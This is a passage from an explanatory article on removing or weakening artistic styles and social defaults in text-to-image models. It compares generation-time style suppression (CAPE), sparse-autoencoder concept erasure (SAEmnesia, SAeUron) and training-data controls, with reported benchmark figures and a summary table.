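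Zhang and colleagues link this to the number of layers involved. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much of the erasure each layer reproduced. Erasing a style depended on about 11 of the 16 layers, erasing an object on about 10, and erasing a celebrity's face on fewer than 4, counted in the same way as the effective number of situations in the previous section. The difference between styles and objects is small. The celebrities' scores came from a face recogniser instead of CLIP, which may explain part of the larger gap between celebrities and the other two groups.

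The result seems to contradict Basu and colleagues, who removed a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by withholding the artist's name from two layers. But Zhang and colleagues measured where an erasure procedure made its changes, and a procedure that adjusts all the layers may change more of them than it needs to remove the style.

### Suppressing a style during generation

Because of these side effects, Zhang and colleagues propose leaving the weights alone. Their method, CAPE, finds the directions in the network's internal activity that carry a style and weakens them while the picture forms. It begins with three prompts, for example:

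- the *anchor*, "a village in the style of Van Gogh";
- the *positive*, "a horse in the style of Van Gogh", which has the same style and different content;
- the *negative*, "a village in the style of Monet", which has the same content and a different style.

The program records the network's activity for each prompt and looks for directions u with a high value of

J(u) = uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

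Σ_AP is the covariance between the activity for the anchor and for the positive, which measures how far the two vary together. Σ_PA is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Σ_AN and Σ_NA do the same for the anchor and the negative, and Σ_AA describes the anchor alone. The numerator is large for directions that the two Van Goghs share. Directions that the two villages share score lower because they make the denominator large, and λ = 0.2 sets the size of this penalty.

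The program keeps the 15 best directions. During generation, it works on self-attention, the operation through which regions of a picture exchange information. From two of the quantities in this operation, the keys K and the values V, it subtracts the part that lies along the chosen directions:

K′ = K − γ · proj(K), V′ = V − γ · proj(V)

The strength γ ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and is highest in regions where the style is strongest, such as a swirling sky. The subtraction removes the style component completely at γ = 1 and reverses it above 1.

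The contrast separates Van Gogh's style from the village, not from the styles of similar painters. In principle it could do both. If the negative prompt named a close contemporary, the formula would also penalize whatever the two painters have in common. But Zhang and colleagues tried five negative styles and found that the results looked much the same, and they did not measure whether the method leaves a similar painter's features intact.

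Other tests suggest that the contrast contributes little. With all three prompts, the pictures' CLIP similarity to a text about the artist's style fell by 2.7 points. It fell by 2.6 points both without the penalty for shared content and with the positive and negative prompts swapped. Using 15 random directions lowered it by 1.7 points, so more than half of the drop may come merely from disturbing the network.

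In the main comparison, with seven artists and 15 pictures for each, the methods' ranking depended on the measure:

| Method | Change in texture | Change in CSD | Drop in CLIP similarity to the style | Requested objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% |
| ESD, cross-attention version | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% |

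CAPE changed brushwork and texture most, but MACE, which edits the weights, and ESD moved the pictures further from the artist's style by the other two measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those two measures also respond to general changes in a picture. That is plausible, but a measure of texture can also rise for reasons other than the removal of a style. They also say that CAPE is less suited to styles that depend on distorted shapes or unusual composition.

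CAPE suppresses a style only when a prompt requests it, so prompts for other painters keep their usual results. It therefore doesn't affect the foxes, because their prompts don't request the illustrator's style. To change them, a developer would have to leave the suppression on for every prompt, and would need a prompt that reliably evokes the illustrator to find the directions to suppress.

Cassano and colleagues also act during generation, using a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary one may split a concept over several features, so that weakening one of them leaves the others active. Their method, SAEmnesia, uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature:

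1. The team starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's activity.
2. For each of the 50 styles and 20 objects, a program picks the feature that is most specific to it.
3. Further training adds the loss −log σ(v), where v is the strength of the assigned feature before weak features drop out, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the feature becomes stronger in pictures that contain the concept. Another term discourages features for styles from rising and falling together with features for objects.
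4. During generation, whenever the feature is more active than average, the program multiplies it by a negative number.

On UnlearnCanvas, this method removed the target style in 96.6 per cent of cases and left 98.7 per cent of the other styles and 99.3 per cent of the objects intact. SAeUron, an earlier method without labels, did about as well on styles, removing the target in 95.8 per cent of cases and preserving 99.1 per cent of the other styles and 99.4 per cent of the objects. The labels helped more with objects, raising the removal rate from 87.2 to 94.7 per cent. They also reduced the number of settings a developer has to try when tuning the method, from 210 per concept to 7.

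The method's reliance on labels is another limitation. When the team labelled only half of the styles, the method erased just 53.1 per cent of the unlabelled styles and left 69.9 per cent of other styles intact. Related concepts also still interfere with each other. The same feature was the most active for both cats and dogs at 10 of the denoising steps, as many as in SAeUron. Erasing more objects also lowers the accuracy for everything else, which was down to 60.9 per cent after the team had removed nine.

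An autoencoder trained without labels is more promising for the fox images, because someone could weaken a feature for violet-edged shadows without knowing the illustrator's name.

### Changing the training data

Controls on training data can prevent a model from learning an association, and artists can apply some of these controls. Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art* reports that the portfolio site ArtStation now marks all work, old and new, as unavailable for AI training unless the artist decides otherwise. The site is also trying to block automated copying, but concedes that public work can still be scraped. Artists can also alter their pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe Glaze, a tool that makes changes too faint to see, so that a model trained on the pictures learns a different style.

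These measures come too late for models that have already trained on the work. They also don't cover pictures by imitators and, as Ren and colleagues showed, don't stop someone from adding the style later with a LoRA.

A developer who knows which pictures are the illustrator's can remove them, as Stability's staff did with watermarked pictures. Removing only some of them may achieve little, because guidance can undo much of the removal. If the developer deletes 90 per cent of the illustrator's work, the illustrator's share falls from 40 to about 6 per cent of the foxes in snow and from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of all pictures. The style is still far more common among foxes than elsewhere, so under the idealised rule with w = 2, about 98 per cent of the generated foxes would have it. In practice, the network might not learn such a rare style at all.

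Another option is to label the style. If every picture by the illustrator carried an extra tag, the plain caption "a fox in snow" would appear only with other artists' pictures, and the model could learn to use the style only when the tag is present. This keeps the illustrator's pictures in the dataset, but it also gives users a word for requesting the style. Pony's clusters show that a model may learn such tags only weakly.

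To control a connotation, the developer has to choose which mix of pictures would be acceptable, and OpenAI says there is no single correct balance. It planned to add more varied examples to the later stages of GPT-4o's training after finding that 79 per cent of the people GPT-4o drew for prompts such as "a doctor" were men, compared with 86 per cent for DALL-E 3. GPT-4o produced more than one gender in 20 attempts for 46 per cent of prompts, compared with 35 per cent for DALL-E 3. The two models differ in many ways, so these figures don't show the effect of any change in the data. OpenAI also tested for overcorrection with prompts that have a historically correct answer, such as "the founding fathers", and GPT-4o's pictures matched expectations 97 per cent of the time.

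### The controls compared

| Where the control acts | What someone must know first | The illustrator's style in "a fox in snow" | The man in a suit for "a successful person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An artist's name, or the default to override | A rule about names has nothing to act on. Requesting another style, such as a photograph, may help. | Requesting another person or setting often helps, but the model may ignore it. |
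| Sampling | A text or an internal feature that captures the association | A description may be too weak as a negative prompt. Weakening a suitable feature could work. | "Man, suit, office" is a usable negative prompt, but another default may take over. |
| Trained weights | A text that evokes the target and little else | There is no name to erase, and erasing the prompt would damage foxes and snow. | Erasing "successful" removes the word's meaning, and erasing "suit" affects other prompts. |
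| Training data | Which pictures show the association, and which mix should replace them | Removing or labelling all of the illustrator's pictures should work, unless imitators' pictures remain or someone adds a LoRA. | More varied pictures should weaken the default, but a text encoder trained on other data may preserve it. |
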